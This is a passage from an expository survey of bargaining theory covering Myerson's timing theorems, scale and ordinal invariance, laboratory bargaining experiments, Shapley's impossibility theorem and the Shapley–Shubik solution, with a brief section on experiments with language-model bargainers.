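Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves two theorems about this effect. The first is that a solution satisfying linearity and Pareto optimality must be utilitarian. Linearity requires the expected utilities to be the same whether the agents settle before or after the uncertainty resolves. The second theorem uses concavity, a weaker condition under which settling early never lowers anyone's expected utility. A solution satisfying concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Neither theorem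 requires the agents to be weighted equally, so "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" here include versions that give agents different fixed weights.

It is easy to see why these two solutions pass. The plan with the highest expected total is the one with the highest total after each result of the toss, so timing makes no difference to the utilitarian solution. For the egalitarian solution, equal gains after heads and equal gains after tails average out to equal expected gains. The agents can therefore always have in advance what they would get by waiting, and sometimes they can improve on it. If an item is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second after heads, and the reverse after tails, waiting gives each agent an expected 2/3. Promising the item to the first agent after heads and to the second after tails gives each an expected 1. (The loser of the toss then gets nothing and would like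 to reopen the deal, so this only works if the contract is binding.)

Myerson's second theorem needs independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without that condition, a solution for two agents can combine scale invariance with safe early agreements. In 1981 Micha Perles and Michael Maschler proposed a scale-invariant solution that meets the same requirement on early agreement, and Kıbrıs lists independence of irrelevant alternatives among the conditions it violates. Two points start at opposite ends of the frontier and move towards each other in matched steps, and the solution is where they meet. The steps match when the product of one agent's gain and the other's loss is the same for both steps. Changing an agent's unit multiplies both products by the same factor, so the steps still match. In the coin-toss example the agents get 1.5 and 0.75 whether they wait or not, and in the running example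 the square-root agent gets 39.7 units. But *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* found that an agent can lose from a larger supply under this solution, even when there is only one good. Peitler cites a 2018 result by Baris that adapts Myerson's argument to a scale-invariant setting and arrives at the relative utilitarian solution.

So the case against scale invariance is stronger for growth than for timing. No symmetric scale-invariant solution can protect everyone when the options grow, whereas the conflict over timing arises only if one also assumes an axiom that critics had disputed since the 1950s.

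### What the comparing solutions cost

Monotonicity is attractive partly because an agent that would lose from a new option has a reason to conceal it or to block the investment that creates it. But guaranteeing monotonicity can waste utility. If the feasible set is a rectangle in which the first agent can get up to 10 and the second up to 1, the egalitarian solution is (1, 1), which wastes 9 points that the first agent could have had without taking anything from the second. This is why Kalai's theorem assumes only weak Pareto optimality. The unused 9 points can be given to the first agent afterwards, but Rachmilevitch shows that the amended solution violates both continuity and step-by-step negotiation.

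The utilitarian solution is Pareto efficient, but it can leave an agent worse off when the set of feasible options grows. If the two firms' new use for the laboratory were worth 3 to the first firm, the utilitarian solution would move from (1, 1) to (3, 0).

Both solutions also need the right unit of utility. In the running example, writing the linear agent's utility as x/100 instead of x has the same effect as writing the other agent's as 100√y instead of √y. Either change lowers the square-root agent's share from 90.5 to 1.0 under the egalitarian solution and raises it from 0.25 to 100 under the utilitarian one.

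Much smaller errors also matter. Changing x/10 to x/20 raises the square-root agent's utilitarian share from 25 units to 100 and lowers its egalitarian share from 38.2 to 17.2. An arbitrator who used the utilitarian solution and misjudged the unit by a factor of two could therefore give that agent all of the resource instead of a quarter.

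## Do bargainers compare payoffs? Laboratory evidence

When two agents bargain over the chance of getting a single dose of medicine, scale-invariant solutions recommend equal chances no matter how unequal the stakes are. Since the 1970s, economists have run much the same negotiation in the laboratory, with cash prizes instead of medicine. Players who knew that the prizes were unequal often agreed on unequal chances that favored the player with the smaller prize.

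Changing the units of a utility function has no observable effect, so experimenters test scale invariance by changing what the players can win in a way that should only multiply their utilities by a constant. To do this, they need to know how the change affects utility, but the early experiments assumed an answer.

### Treating money as utility

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment that Nydegger and Owen published in 1975. Thirty pairs of undergraduates each bargained once, face to face, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the first, pairs divided a dollar. In the second, they did the same, but one player could receive at most 60 cents. All 20 of these pairs agreed on 50 cents each. In the third, pairs divided 60 chips, which were worth 1 cent each to player A and 2 cents each to player B.

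If utility equals money, dividing the chips is the same problem as dividing the dollar, with A's payoffs multiplied by 0.6 and B's by 1.2. A scale-invariant solution that treats the players alike and wastes nothing must give each of them 30 chips, worth 30 cents to A and 60 cents to B. All ten pairs instead gave A 40 chips and B 20, so each player earned 40 cents.

Game theorists found this kind of design unpersuasive, according to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*. The theory represents every difference between bargainers as a difference in utility, but the experiment assumed that everyone's utility was the same.

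The objection is fair, but it doesn't easily explain the result. Suppose both players have the same utility function for money, of any increasing shape. At 40 cents each, moving one chip from A to B costs A 1 cent and gives B 2 cents. Both players are at the same point on the same curve, so the product of their utilities rises, and 40–20 can't be the Nash solution. For it to be the Nash solution, an extra cent would have to raise A's utility by twice the percentage that it raised B's. This would have to hold in all ten pairs, although the players differed only in their role.

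### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf removed the assumption in 1979 with what they called a binary lottery game. Each player has a large prize and a small prize, which may differ from the other player's, and the two bargain over how to divide lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets has a 40% chance of winning the large prize and otherwise gets the small one. If the players don't agree, both get their small prizes.

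If each player's utility is set at 0 for the small prize and 1 for the large one, a 40% chance of the large prize has an expected utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that attitudes to risk affect only choices that involve three or more possible outcomes, and each player here faces only two.

The linear and square-root agents of the running example would be indistinguishable in such a game. If each could win 100 units, a share p of the tickets would give the linear agent a utility of 100p and the square-root agent 10(1 − p). The product of these utilities is largest at p = 1/2, so the difference in attitudes that produced the 66.7–33.3 split has no effect. Raising one player's prize from $1.25 to $3.75 multiplies that player's utilities by a positive number. Whatever that number is, the product is still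 largest at the same p.

In the 1979 experiment, each player sat at an isolated computer terminal and played four games against different anonymous opponents. The small prize was always zero. In two of the games, player 2 could receive at most 60% of the tickets. Players in eleven pairs knew both large prizes, while players in eight pairs knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average lead over player 2, in percentage points of the tickets.

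| Large prizes (player 1, player 2) | Cap on player 2 | Lead under the Nash solution | Lead that equalizes expected money | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | none | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes split the lottery tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes and these were unequal, agreements moved towards equal expected money. The player with the smaller prize got 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets, a split of about 67–33. That is roughly two thirds of the way from 50–50 to 75–25, the split that equalizes expected money. Roth adds that agreements in these games tended to cluster around either the equal split of tickets or the split that equalizes expected winnings.

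This result contradicts scale invariance. The games with $1 prizes differ from those with unequal prizes only in prize size, which rescales the players' utilities and should not change how they divide the tickets.

The effect of knowledge is a problem for a much larger class of theories, those that use only the feasible set and the disagreement point. They predict the same agreement whether or not the players know each other's prizes because, as Roth and Schoumaker (1982) point out in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, this knowledge doesn't change the set of feasible utilities. Players who knew only their own prize still knew each other's utility from any division, since it equals the share of tickets. The egalitarian solution belongs to this class. It might choose 75–25 if money supplied the common unit, but it would then do so whether or not the players knew the prizes.

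The two scale-invariant solutions also make different predictions in the capped games. With a 60% cap, player 2's largest possible gain is 60 and player 1's is 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 a lead of 25 points. The players who knew only their own prizes stayed close to the Nash solution's prediction of no lead.

### Chips as a unit

The Nash solution recommends an equal split of the tickets, but players would also choose that split if they simply divided whatever they were bargaining over equally. The experiment that Roth and Malouf reported in 1982 was designed to distinguish these two explanations. Forty-six pairs of students, mostly sophomores in an introductory business course, divided chips with a direct cash value in four games, with 12 minutes for each. A chip was worth 1 cent to both players in some pairs, and 1 cent to player 1 and 3 cents to player 2 in the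 others. In some pairs both players knew both values, and in others each player knew only their own.

In two of the games, player 1 had to give up two chips for each chip player 2 gained. Player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, unless a cap applied. Both players could see this trade-off on their screens, even when the cash values were private. If utility is linear in money, the Nash solution gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, respectively.

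The pairs with private values ignored it. Player 1's lead in these two games averaged between 2 and 7 chips, compared with 37.5 under the Nash solution, because most pairs settled on 50 chips each. So the earlier agreement with the Nash solution probably came from a habit of equal division, which happened to match it when the commodity was lottery tickets. (Since chips paid cash directly, this test does assume that utility is roughly linear over a few dollars.)

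When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, player 1's average lead ranged from 35 to 52 chips across the four games. Of the 41 efficient agreements in this group, 37 lay between equal chips and equal money. The agreements lacked the uniformity that Nydegger and Owen had found. Roth and Malouf attribute that uniformity to face-to-face bargaining, in which social pressure can easily outweigh a few cents.

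Players usually accepted an unequal split when equality would have wasted some of one player's chances. In a lottery game from a related study, player 1 could have up to 60% of the tickets and player 2 up to 30%, and one player's share did not reduce what the other could have. The egalitarian solution gives each player 30% and wastes the rest of player 1's chances. In 17 of 19 trials the players chose 60–30, and only one pair chose 30–30. When exact equality meant 40–40 and the most equal efficient agreement was 50–40, 10 of 19 pairs chose 50–40, one chose 40–40, and four failed to agree. Even players who otherwise aim for equality therefore mostly avoid the waste that Kalai's theorem permits when they reach real agreements.

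### Whose knowledge matters

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested which player's knowledge produced the effect. One player in each pair could win $20 and the other $5. In the four conditions, both players knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or neither did. Each condition had two versions. In one, who knew what was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the other, players were unsure what their opponents knew.

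The agreements depended on whether the $5 player knew about the $20 prize. When this player did not know, agreements had a single peak at 50–50. When the player knew, a second peak appeared at 20–80, where each player expects to win $4. Roth reports that this happened whether or not the $20 player also knew both prizes.

Common knowledge affected how often the talks failed. The lecture slides give these disagreement rates:

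| Who knows both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and couldn't be sure whether the $20 player knew them too. The $20 player might honestly doubt that the opponent's prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell honest doubt from a bargaining ploy.

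In the version without common knowledge, informed $5 players obtained better terms but reached agreement less often, so their average winnings were about the same as those of uninformed ones. Roth takes this as evidence that the informed players weren't just making unrealistic demands. Given how their opponents behaved, they couldn't have done better by bargaining like players in another condition.

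### Focal points, fairness and money

These results show that bargainers respond to information about money that the theory treats as irrelevant, but it is less clear that they compare utilities. Equal tickets and equal money may instead be focal points, agreements that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to accept them. Knowing the prizes would then matter because it makes equal money stand out as well as equal tickets.

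Roth, Malouf and Murnighan found in 1981 that unequal prizes affected bargaining only when players knew the prizes' value in money. They stated the prizes in chips with a cash value, and some players learned how many chips the opponent could win but not what the chips were worth. These players could make the same arguments about unequal chips that others had made about unequal dollars. Yet they tended to divide the tickets equally, as though they knew nothing about the other prize.

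Roth and Schoumaker attribute this to what bargainers expect their opponents to accept. In their experiment, one player always had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, and both knew this. Each player played 25 games. In two of the three groups, the opponent in the first 15 games was secretly a computer, programmed to hold out for or accept a split of roughly 20–80 in one group and 50–50 in the other. After that the players faced each other and could see how their opponents had done in the last five of those games. The groups' different expectations persisted, and their payoffs differed accordingly. Since the prizes and the information about them were the same throughout, a preference for equal gains can't explain the difference.

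A second reply is that players care about fairness. If the $5 player dislikes getting less than the opponent, then half the tickets are worth less to that player when the opponent's prize is $20. Utility then no longer equals the share of tickets, so an unequal division might be the Nash solution for the players' true utilities. Roth and Malouf object to inferring such utilities from the bargaining itself, because any agreement can be made to fit the theory if the utilities are adjusted afterward. To defend the Nash solution as a prediction, one would have to measure the players' concern for fairness separately and then show that it leads to the observed split.

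Equal money also does not mean equal utility. A dollar may matter much more to one student than to another, and the players knew only the dollars. The experiments establish that people compare payoffs in money when they can see both sides' payoffs, even if money measures neither person's utility. This undermines the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as predictions for such cases, but it has little bearing on their use as advice to an arbitrator.

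### Testing the axioms directly

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tests the axioms behind bargaining solutions one at a time, with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens by exchanging offers and chat messages. The hens laid eggs, which the experimenters bought for 1 euro cent or 1 yen each. An on-screen calculator showed both players' earnings from any division.

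When two players divided 150 hens that each laid one egg, 94 of 105 pairs agreed on equal numbers of hens. When one player's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the most common agreement was 50 hens for the player with the more productive farm and 100 for the other, so that both earned 100 eggs. Scale invariance requires 75 hens each in both cases. Across all 12 bargaining situations, players received about 16 fewer hens for each extra egg per hen on their own farm, and about 20 more for each extra egg per hen on the other farm.

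Like Nydegger and Owen, Navarro and Veszteg paid subjects in money rather than lottery tickets, and the argument from a shared utility function applies here too. If both players earn 100 and have the same utility function, moving a hen to the more productive farm would raise the Nash product. Curved utility therefore can't explain the agreement on equal earnings unless different kinds of people somehow ended up in the two roles.

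Players sometimes agreed to equal division even when one of them would have earned more by refusing to agree. In one situation, a player would have earned 180 by refusing, while equal division would have given that player 100. Just over half of the agreements in that situation left this player with less than 180. Most theorists have assumed that nobody accepts such a deal and considered this too obvious to need testing. Equal division became rare, however, when it would have meant a player giving up 62% or more of the disagreement payoff. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the lower disagreement payoff had refused to earn less than the other.

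The data supported efficiency, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity. Bargainers most often agreed to divide the money equally. On average, the "deal-me-out" solution gave the closest predictions. It divides the money equally unless a player could get more by walking away, in which case that player gets exactly the disagreement payoff and the other keeps the rest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions performed poorly.

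In a later experiment, the same economists, Navarro and Veszteg, varied what the players knew about each other. The conference abstract of *On scale invariance* reports support for scale invariance when the relevant information was private and when rescaling changed only the top and bottom of the utility scale, but no support when rescaling changed the scale's units. This fits the older results, in which players divided lottery tickets equally when prizes were private but did not reach the Nash solution when they could see the trade-off between chips.

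### When a dollar buys more for one side

If bargainers equalize money because they take it as a sign of benefit, they should stop equalizing it when they know that a dollar benefits one of them more. Boarini, Laslier and Robin (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility in bargaining*, tested this with students in Delhi and Grenoble. In their ultimatum game, a sender proposed how to divide $10, and the receiver either accepted or left both with nothing. The instructions listed each country's income per head and the local prices of items such as coffee and cinema tickets. A dollar bought four or five times as much in India, and average income was about 50 times higher in France.

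Players who wanted to reduce inequality between rich and poor would give the Indian student more than half of the $10. Players who wanted to equalize what each side could buy with its share would give the Indian student less than half, about $2 if prices in India are a quarter as high. Players who compared only dollar amounts would choose $5 each.

| Sender and receiver | Average offer, all six rounds | Average offer, last round | Rejection rate for offers below $3 |
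|---|---|---|---|
| French to French | $3.48 | $3.70 | 60% |
| Indian to French | $3.92 | $3.87 | 55% |
| Indian to Indian | $3.53 | $2.98 | 25% |
| French to Indian | $2.63 | $2.37 | 19% |

Nothing suggests that the players compensated for differences in wealth, since the poorer side did worse. Boarini and colleagues conclude that the players compared purchasing power within the game. The French senders' offers fell towards $2, which is consistent with this conclusion. The Indian senders' offers fit it much less well, because they offered less than half the money and equal purchasing power would have required about $8.

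Indian receivers also accepted low offers from other Indians almost as readily as from French senders, although $2 gives equal purchasing power only when the sender is French. Over six rounds, offers to Indian receivers fell while offers to French receivers stayed roughly constant. Senders may therefore have learned how little Indian receivers would accept, which would explain part of the pattern. So the evidence against compensation for wealth is clearer than the evidence for equal purchasing power.

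Self-interest also influences which standard of equality people adopt. Boarini and colleagues describe a 1996 ultimatum experiment by Kagel and others in which players divided 100 tokens that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Senders whose tokens were worth more offered about half the tokens in the first three rounds, and raised their offers after receivers rejected many of them. Senders whose tokens were worth less offered about 25, which equalized the money. Each group's first offers followed the kind of equality that left it better off, much as the $5 players brought up equal money when they learned of the $20 prize.

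### Language models as bargainers

Experiments with language models have mostly tested how well they bargain and how people treat them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three people traded coloured chips over nine turns. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. After 216 people had played, groups of language-model agents replayed the same games with the same starting chips. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded. A third population was made up of Bayesian agents, programs that estimated the other players' values from their decisions and chose the trade with the highest expected profit.

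The Bayesian agents gained the most, although other players rejected many of their offers. GPT-4o gained about as much as the human players, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained less. People tended to propose exchanges of roughly equal numbers of chips, even though a chip of one colour could be worth several times as much as a chip of another. The language models did not, and sometimes offered up to five chips for one. The human proposals resemble the equal division of chips in Roth and Malouf's private-value games, where people also measured deals by the number of chips, which everyone could see. The resemblance is only suggestive, because swapping chips of different colours is a different task from dividing one stock of chips.

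Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, paired people with each other or with a GPT-based agent. They took turns proposing how to divide 100 points over at most three stages, and the points lost value with delay. In one treatment, the agent's earnings could go to another participant. People offered more to human opponents than to the agent. Linking the agent's earnings to a person didn't significantly raise offers to the agent, but it made people more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers. People seem to accept an unequal split more readily when someone can benefit from the larger share.

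Fu and colleagues also review work in which details outside the payoffs affect what language models do. A 2026 study by Sinha and others found that the language of the prompt changed opening offers and the division of the gains. Like the knowledge of prizes in the 1979 study, the language of the prompt affects the agreement but is not part of a description of the feasible utilities.

In the chip-trading experiment, Qian and colleagues kept the values private in every game. In the alternating-offers experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the opponent and who received its earnings, but not what one side knew about the other's payoffs. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a language model with a $5 prize would demand more of the tickets after learning that its opponent could win $20.

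## Solutions that use only rankings

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are unaffected by the unit of each agent's utility, but they use the relative sizes of that agent's own gains. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures these sizes by the agent's choices between lotteries. Often nobody has that information. A mediator may know that a union prefers a 4% raise to a 3% raise without knowing which gambles it would accept to get the larger one. Those who share Arrow's and Rawls's objection to such numbers may want to leave them out even when they are available. Rankings are also easier to elicit, as Zhang and Zhang (2008) point out in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*.

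A solution that uses only rankings must be ordinally invariant, and the tariff example showed that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are not. If the agents' utilities are xᵃ and yᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1, the Nash solution gives the second agent b/(a + b) of the resource. Changing a and b preserves both agents' rankings, but any split that gives both agents something is the Nash solution for some a and b. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator who knows only that both agents prefer more to less therefore cannot use either solution to narrow down the split.

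The egalitarian solution needs different information, as Safra and Samet (2004) note in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*. If disagreement gives both agents the same utility, applying one order-preserving transformation to both agents' utilities leaves the egalitarian agreement unchanged, because equal utilities stay equal. Transforming only one agent's utility changes the agreement. The solution therefore requires a shared utility scale, though differences in utility on that scale need not be meaningful.

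### Shapley's impossibility theorem

With two players, ordinal invariance rules out every reasonable solution. To see why, suppose the players divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they disagree. Their utilities equal the amounts they receive, x and y, so the frontier is x + y = 1.

We can now replace the first player's utility with x² and the second's with 1 − (1 − y)². Both functions still rise with the player's amount and run from 0 to 1. An agreement with utilities (x, 1 − x) now has utilities (x², 1 − x²), which also add up to 1. The utilities of wasteful agreements still add up to less than 1, and disagreement stays at (0, 0). The feasible set and the disagreement point are unchanged, so any bargaining solution must choose the same pair of utility numbers as before.

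Suppose that pair is (1/2, 1/2). Before the change, it gives each player half a unit. After the change, x² = 1/2, so the first player gets 0.71 units and the second gets 0.29. The agreement changes even though neither player's ranking does.

An ordinally invariant solution must therefore choose a pair of utilities that the transformation leaves unchanged. Since x² equals x only at 0 and 1, and 1 − (1 − y)² equals y only at 0 and 1, only four pairs qualify. The pair (0, 0) is disagreement, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are dictatorial and give everything to one player, and (1, 1) isn't feasible.

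The result holds for every two-player problem whose frontier is continuous and always slopes downward, because each such problem can be converted into the problem with frontier x + y = 1. The conversion rescales the first player's utility to run from 0 to 1, then sets the second player's utility at each frontier point to 1 minus the first player's. This preserves the second player's ranking, because the second player's utility still rises along the frontier as the first player's falls. An ordinally invariant solution must then pick the corresponding point in every problem, so it always picks disagreement or always makes the same player the dictator.

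No ordinally invariant rule for two agents always makes both of them better off than at disagreement. Lloyd Shapley proved this theorem in the 1969 paper that also introduced his principle of weights, and Kıbrıs (2004) states it in this form in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*.

A bargaining problem in Nash's form contains only utility pairs, and the line x + y = 1 doesn't show which point corresponds to equal amounts of the good. Splitting the good 50–50 is therefore not a counterexample, even though that rule doesn't use utilities.

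### What a third player adds

Suppose three players divide one unit, so the frontier is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1. Consider changes f₁, f₂ and f₃ to their utilities that leave the problem unchanged. When the third player gets nothing, the other two must still be on the frontier, so f₁(x) + f₂(1 − x) = 1. With two players, this is the only condition, and any f₁ can satisfy it with a matching f₂.

With three players, the condition must hold for every pair, which forces all three players to have the same function f. So f(x) + f(1 − x) = 1, which means f(1/2) = 1/2 and the midpoint can't move. Agreements that give something to all three players add the condition f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and the only increasing function that satisfies it and runs from 0 to 1 is f(x) = x. No relabelling can therefore move any point while leaving the problem unchanged, so Shapley's proof no longer works.

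The level 1/2 can be identified without any unit of utility. It is the level that any two players can reach together when the third gets only its disagreement payoff. In a general problem with disagreement point (d₁, d₂, d₃), the corresponding levels are the numbers p₁, p₂ and p₃ for which these three points all lie on the frontier:

(p₁, p₂, d₃), (p₁, d₂, p₃), (d₁, p₂, p₃)

Exactly one such triple exists. With player 3 held at disagreement, moving along the frontier from player 2's best outcome to player 1's raises player 1's level and lowers player 2's. The most that player 3 could have alongside player 1's level therefore falls, while the most that player 3 could have alongside player 2's level rises. These two amounts are equal at exactly one point.

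### The Shapley–Shubik solution

The triple (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) isn't feasible because it adds up to 1.5. The Shapley–Shubik solution, which Martin Shubik published in 1982, repeats the step with the new levels in place of the disagreement payoffs. If the third player gets 1/2, the other two can have 1/4 each. Giving all three players 1/4 is feasible but leaves a quarter of the good unused. If the third player gets 1/4, the other two can have 3/8 each, but all three can't have 3/8. The next level is 5/16.

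Each term is half as far from 1/3 as the previous one and on the opposite side, so the sequence converges to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Kıbrıs computes the same sequence by averaging the two previous terms, so 3/8 is halfway between 1/2 and 1/4, and 5/16 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/8.

When three agents divide a single good, the Shapley–Shubik solution gives them equal amounts, whatever their attitudes to risk. If a second linear agent joins the running example, the Nash solution gives the linear agents 40 units each and the square-root agent 20, while the Shapley–Shubik solution gives each agent 33.3. Kıbrıs suggested that this might help explain why equal division is so common in bargaining experiments, but knew of no experiments with three agents. The classic experiments of Nydegger, Owen, Roth and Malouf all had two players, a case in which no such solution exists.

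The agreement depends on what pairs of players could obtain together, so it does not always give the players equal utility. In an example from Kıbrıs, the frontier is first u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 24 and each player gets 8. Kıbrıs then removes some of the options that are worst for player 1, so that when player 1 gets nothing, players 2 and 3 can get only 10 each instead of 12. The agreement (8, 8, 8) is still available and efficient, but repeating the construction on the smaller set gives about (10.7, 6.7, 6.7). Player 1 gains because the other two have less to gain from a deal that excludes it.

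The Shapley–Shubik solution violates Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Kıbrıs shows that no ordinally invariant rule can satisfy that axiom together with Pareto optimality and symmetry. A weaker version of independence requires the outcome to stay the same when options are removed only if the frontier points used to construct it all remain, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the one-unit problem. For three agents, the Shapley–Shubik solution is the only rule that satisfies this version together with ordinal invariance, Pareto optimality and symmetry. If the axiom also applied when even one of those points was removed, no rule would satisfy all four conditions.

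In *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2004) finds that, among the infinitely many ordinally invariant rules for three agents, the Shapley–Shubik solution is the only symmetric one that satisfies Pareto optimality and a form of monotonicity. A stronger form of monotonicity leaves only dictatorial rules.

Kıbrıs also shows that the solution equalizes gains under a suitable normalization. This normalization must fix the values between disagreement at 0 and the best outcome at 1, as well as those endpoints, because an ordinal utility function can still be stretched or shrunk anywhere between them. It does this by requiring the frontier to pass through a network of points copied from the one-unit problem. Under this normalization, the Shapley–Shubik solution gives each player 1/3 and coincides with both the egalitarian and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. As with relative utilitarianism,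 one could read the normalization as a stipulated comparison, in which two players' utility levels are equal when those levels play the same part in the construction.

### Reaching the solution by making offers

*A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game in which self-interested players reach this solution. One player proposes a division and a second accepts or rejects it. If the second accepts, the third player, called the pivot, can make a rival offer to either of them. Whoever receives the rival offer chooses between it and the first deal, and the player left out can usually demand another round. If the rounds run out, everyone gets the disagreement payoff.

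Suppose there is one round and one unit to divide. The pivot can win over either player by matching that player's share in the first deal, so it chooses the player with the smaller share and leaves the other with nothing. The proposer wants the pivot to choose it, but also wants as large a share as possible, so it proposes an even split with the responder. The pivot then matches the proposer's half and keeps the other half. With more rounds, players compare each offer with what they would get in the next round, which produces the numbers in the Shapley–Shubik construction.

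| Rounds available | Proposer | Responder | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 5/16 |

The game has no random moves, since players would need more than a ranking to evaluate a lottery. It needs two assumptions about ties to guarantee these payoffs. Players who are indifferent must prefer to finish early, and if the proposer has offered the pivot too little, an indifferent pivot must choose the partner that hurts the proposer most. In the one-round game, the responder gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, and the prediction depends on its accepting. Because the equilibrium depends so heavily on how players break ties, the game is weak evidence about how real bargainers would behave.

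### More than three players

The first step of the construction is to find a list of payoff levels, one per player, such that when any one player gets only its disagreement payoff, the others can just reach their levels. Safra and Samet call this list a ground point and prove that at least one exists for three or more players. When four players divide one unit, the only ground point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and repeating the step gives each player 2/9, then 7/27, and so on towards 1/4. But Yves Sprumont found a four-player problem with several ground points. The argument for uniqueness with three players does not extend to four because it relies on moving along a curve, and with four players the search is over a surface.

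Safra and Samet construct the next point from each player's lowest level among the ground points when the current point is below the frontier, and from the highest when it is above. The lowest number stays the lowest under any order-preserving change, and the highest stays the highest. Averaging the ground points would not be ordinally invariant, because such a change can move the average of two numbers relative to the numbers. The resulting point may not be a ground point, but repeating the step still leads to the frontier. The solution is ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric.

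In a later paper, *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, Samet and Safra (2005) present a construction that doesn't need ground points. It varies one player's utility at a time and tracks what the other players could expect as their remaining options grow or shrink. A weight between 0 and 1 determines how those expectations are formed. One extreme value gives an extension of the Shapley–Shubik solution, and the other values give a continuum of solutions, all ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric.

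So ordinal invariance is too strict for two players and, with these standard axioms, too permissive for three or more. Choosing from this continuum using only rankings therefore requires other grounds. Kıbrıs's axioms provide them for three players, but Kıbrıs limited the analysis to three because in 2004 he knew of no equally convenient ordinal normalization for larger groups.

### What two players can add to their rankings

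The theorem assumes that a solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. Two players can therefore avoid its conclusion by supplying more information, which need not be about the size of anyone's utility. Vidal-Puga mentions work by David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein that uses the physical goods behind the utilities, much as the 50–50 rule does.

*Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) adds to the bargaining problem the order in which options become available. The feasible set grows over time, and each agreement serves as the disagreement point for the next. At every moment, the players gain utility in the same ratio at which the current frontier trades one player's utility for the other's. If moving along the frontier takes two points from the first player for each point it gives the second, the first player gains twice as many points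 as the second at that moment.

This solution follows from five axioms: efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, and two conditions on the path of agreements. Restarting from an interim agreement must lead along the same path, and the path's direction must depend continuously on the options near the current agreement. The axioms imply ordinal invariance without assuming it, because only small changes matter at each moment, and any smooth transformation of utility is almost linear over a small enough range. For the same reason, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both approach a 50–50 split when the linear and square-root agents bargain in many tiny stages.

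However, the result depends on the agenda. Suppose that at time t, between 0 and 1, the linear agent could have at most 100t units and the square-root agent at most 100t³, with a straight-line trade-off between the two. At t = 1 they face the same 100-unit frontier as before, but the path now ends with 75 units for the linear agent and 25 for the other. The linear agent does better because its options arrive earlier. At t = 1/2 it could have up to 50 units, and the other agent only 12.5. The method therefore replaces a dispute about units of utility with one about the agenda, which an existing timetable, such as annual wage talks, may settle.

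Zhang and Zhang add a logical structure in which each player lists its demands in order of how firmly it will defend them. The solution keeps the top levels of both lists, down to the lowest level at which they are still consistent, plus any lower demands that are not part of a conflict. In their example, a husband wants a new car first and a domestic holiday second. His wife wants an overseas holiday, then a new kitchen, then to avoid a loan. They can take only one holiday, and a car plus an overseas holiday would require a loan. Their first demands are compatible, so they agree on the car, the overseas holiday and the kitchen, and take the loan. If he ranks the domestic holiday above the car, their first demands conflict and they agree only on the kitchen.

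This method treats the second level of one list as equivalent to the second level of the other, which is an interpersonal comparison. When the players divide something continuous, the result depends on the steps chosen for each list, and these steps add information that an ordinal ranking leaves out. If both players raise their demands for a cake in steps of 5%, they get half each. If one uses steps of 10% instead, the agreement guarantees that player 60% and the other 30%, although both still rank more cake above less. In Zhang and Zhang's cake example, the steps follow a linear scale for one player and a squared scale for the other. The linear player gets between 34% and 42%, close to the 33.3% and 38.2% that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas give for those utilities.

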